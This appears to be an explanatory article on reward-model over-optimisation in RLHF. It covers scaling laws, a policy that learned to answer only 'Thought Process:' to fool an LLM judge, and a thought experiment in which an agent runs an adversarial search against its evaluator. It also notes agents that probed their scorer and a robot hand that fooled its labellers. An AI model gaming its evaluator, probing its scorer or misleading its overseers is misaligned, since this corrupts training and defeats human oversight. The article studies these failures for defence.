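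That similarity suggests that many of the errors were easy to reach. Best-of-n never changes the policy and only selects among responses the starting policy wrote, up to 60,000 per prompt in the largest experiment. If quality falls as best-of-n selects responses with higher proxy scores, those samples must already include responses that trigger the errors. Reinforcement learning may have exploited many of the same errors, but the curves could be similar even if the responses were not.

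Random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose true quality X and the reward model's error Z are independent, follow bell curves and average zero. Among responses with a proxy score of s, the average quality is

s · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) ).

If the two variances are equal, quality rises by half a point for every extra point of score, so the policy never gets worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They mention that in other experiments in the same setting, policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

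A larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were much weaker than current models.

The amount of preference data matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality can improve:

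gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this simplified model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, so the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response in the data. Increasing K beyond log(1 + 2pM) therefore doesn't raise the limit any further.

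Their largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If only the comparisons for the same prompt are relevant, 2pM is 600 and the useful budget is about 6.4 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons would add only about 0.7 nats. Real reward models also learn from other prompts, so they may support a larger budget, but 6.4 nats is far below the 250 nats of the worst summaries. The square-root law fitted the measured gold scores closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. Aouad and colleagues tested it with best-of-n and by directly reweighting the starting policy, so the fit may not hold for policy-gradient training.

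### A judge that accepted the first line

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an exploit discovered when a training run failed. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. For each response, the judge read the question and a reference answer, then replied YES or NO. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply.

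On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3% only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses.

The researchers then gave "Thought process:" to other judges as the entire answer. The table shows how often each judge accepted it on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
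|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.7% | 24.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| o1 | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. The most effective string also varied. A single blank space fooled Claude 4 Sonnet on 57.7% of the MATH problems, more than twice as often as "Thought process:" did. Based on Lyu and colleagues' results on exposure, a policy trained with Claude as its judge might still have settled on the opening line if it rarely wrote a blank response.

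"Thought process:" is an ordinary way to begin a solution, so the policy already wrote those words and only had to stop after them. The run sampled four responses per question, or at most 120,000 in total. If the starting policy had stopped there only once in a million responses, the run would probably never have sampled the exploit from it. Either the starting policy wrote bare opening lines more often than that, or the policy reached them through progressively shorter answers.

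The run included a KL penalty with an initial coefficient of 0.01. Even if bare opening lines started out at one in a million, always writing them would have added only about 14 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.14 points of reward, while a YES earned a full point. The researchers also normalised the rewards, so the actual ratio of penalty to reward would have been somewhat different, but a penalty this weak could hardly have outweighed the reward from the exploit.

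The judge's prompt contributed to the error too. When the researchers removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, the 72B judge's average acceptance rate for ten such strings fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. They suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer. A judge that did this would accept almost any response to a problem it could solve, so the policy's own tendencies would largely determine which wrongly accepted response it learned to produce.

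Retraining the judges also worked. The researchers took 20,000 solutions by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. Judges trained with these examples accepted almost none of the test strings, even though the training data did not include them.

### Odd wording that the evaluator never rewarded

A policy can also develop odd wording without any evaluator error. Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before the final answer, but the evaluator often scores only the answer, so the policy gets no reward for making the trace readable.

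Policy-gradient updates still change how the trace is written, because every token in a response receives the same advantage. Suppose one of eight attempts solves a problem, and its trace uses "vantage" instead of the more usual "view". The update makes "vantage" more likely, along with the steps that solved the problem. If the word has no effect on the answer, it will appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, and the updates will cancel on average. They will not cancel exactly in a finite run, so the policy's vocabulary can drift. McAllister and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for some artefacts in generated images.

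Odd wording could also help the policy. An abbreviation that means nothing to a human reader might let the policy keep track of an intermediate result, and training would then reinforce it because the answers improved. Researchers could distinguish this from random drift by replacing the odd words with ordinary ones and checking whether the policy still reached the right answer.

An input-gradient attack on the same evaluator would not produce such wording. If the trace is not part of the evaluator's input, the evaluator's gradient with respect to the trace is zero. Unreadable reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a policy has found the kind of input that GCG finds.

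### Agents that could run their own search

In the cases so far, a policy-gradient search could find a string only if the policy was likely to write it. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as a command line, could get around this limit. It might write a program that runs GCG on the evaluator, then submit the string the program finds.

Suppose an agent runs a search in one of every 1,000 attempts and half of those searches succeed. It would then submit a high-scoring string once in 2,000 attempts, or about once every four steps in a run with 512 attempts per step. Policy-gradient training could reinforce the decision to search, and the agent would soon search regularly.

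The KL penalty would offer little protection. Once the program has printed the string, both the trained policy and the reference policy assign high probability to copying it, so the copied tokens add almost nothing to the divergence. Most of the penalty would come from the decision to search. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from one in 2,000 attempts to nearly all of them adds about 7.6 nats, whereas Kwa and colleagues' string would add 1,339.7 nats if the policy wrote it unaided.

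How well this worked would depend on whether the agent had the evaluator's weights, only its scores, or neither.

This is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence that agents investigate how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how its scorer worked. In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once policies could deliberately manipulate the evaluator. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this.

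### Whether the evaluator has to withstand attack

AI safety researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. Some think reinforcement learning on a learned reward is highly vulnerable to exploitation, because the evaluator supplies the training signal and exploiting its errors is a direct way to earn reward. They also point out that few neural networks withstand a determined attacker, despite years of work on adversarial attacks, and they expect a policy to find new errors faster than people can correct them.

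Others reply that RLHF can work with a flawed reward model because it needs correct scores only for responses that the current policy is likely to write. If training exploits an error, the bad responses appear in the next batch that people label, and the updated reward model learns to score them lower. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in the meantime. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly increases the number of labels required.

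The summarisation project partly fits this more optimistic view. The researchers alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining their models, and their main policies improved. The worst summaries came from optimising hard against one fixed reward model, and labellers easily recognised them as bad. But nobody ran the same training with and without fresh labels, so the project does not show how much the new labels helped.

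Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · ( α − β · log(d/k) ) = d · ( α − β · log d + β · log k ).

The last term is the gain from fresh labels, about 2.3 · β · d with ten rounds. But the formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that each round starts afresh, which is close to assuming that the correction works. The researchers expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

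The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived seems less encouraging, because doubling the data adds so little to the useful KL budget. But the limit applies only when the choice of pairs to compare does not depend on which responses are good. Collecting fresh labels on a partly trained policy's responses breaks that condition, because earlier labels have already steered the policy towards certain responses. Fresh labels could therefore be much more useful than the same number collected in advance.

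The KL penalty has a weaker record. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without the penalty had similar gold scores at the same KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It helped only by keeping the policy from moving too far from its starting point, and choosing its strength requires some other measure of quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The run that collapsed to "Thought Process:" also had a penalty, although a weak one.

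Another suggestion is to do without the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant.

The constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy can then learn directly from human comparisons, with no separate evaluator to exploit.

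That does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure the quality of policies trained by DPO and related methods. As the policies moved away from the starting model, quality followed the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Basic DPO does not search for high-scoring responses during training, so at least some over-optimisation comes from learning too much from limited comparisons.

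Another argument against requiring a robust evaluator is that developers deploy the policy, not the reward model. A gibberish string that would score +44 has no effect on training if the policy never writes it. The policy also may not be trying to get high scores, and training can give it a useful habit even if the evaluator would fail on many other inputs. But with the Reddit summaries, training moved the policy step by step towards responses it would never have sampled at first. The argument would also be much weaker for an agent that deliberately searched for high-scoring inputs.

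The two sides also disagree about whether exploiting a reward model is dangerous or merely wasteful. A policy that answers every question with "Thought Process:" is useless, so its developers have good reason to fix it. It would be more worrying if rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, taught the policy something that later corrections hid rather than removed, but none of the runs described here tested for that.

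Fresh labels also help only if people can recognise the error. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. It fooled the people giving the feedback, so more of their labels would have reinforced the behaviour. Gao and colleagues' experiments could not detect this type of failure because they treated the gold model's scores as the truth.

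Published cases probably give a distorted picture of what policies find, because some errors are easier to notice than others. Misspelled complaints and two-word answers are easy to spot, and a sudden drop in response length shows up on a training chart. A policy that becomes slightly more confident when it is wrong is harder to detect. Unless its developers check its responses against human judgments or known answers, they may see only a rising reward and report the run as a success.
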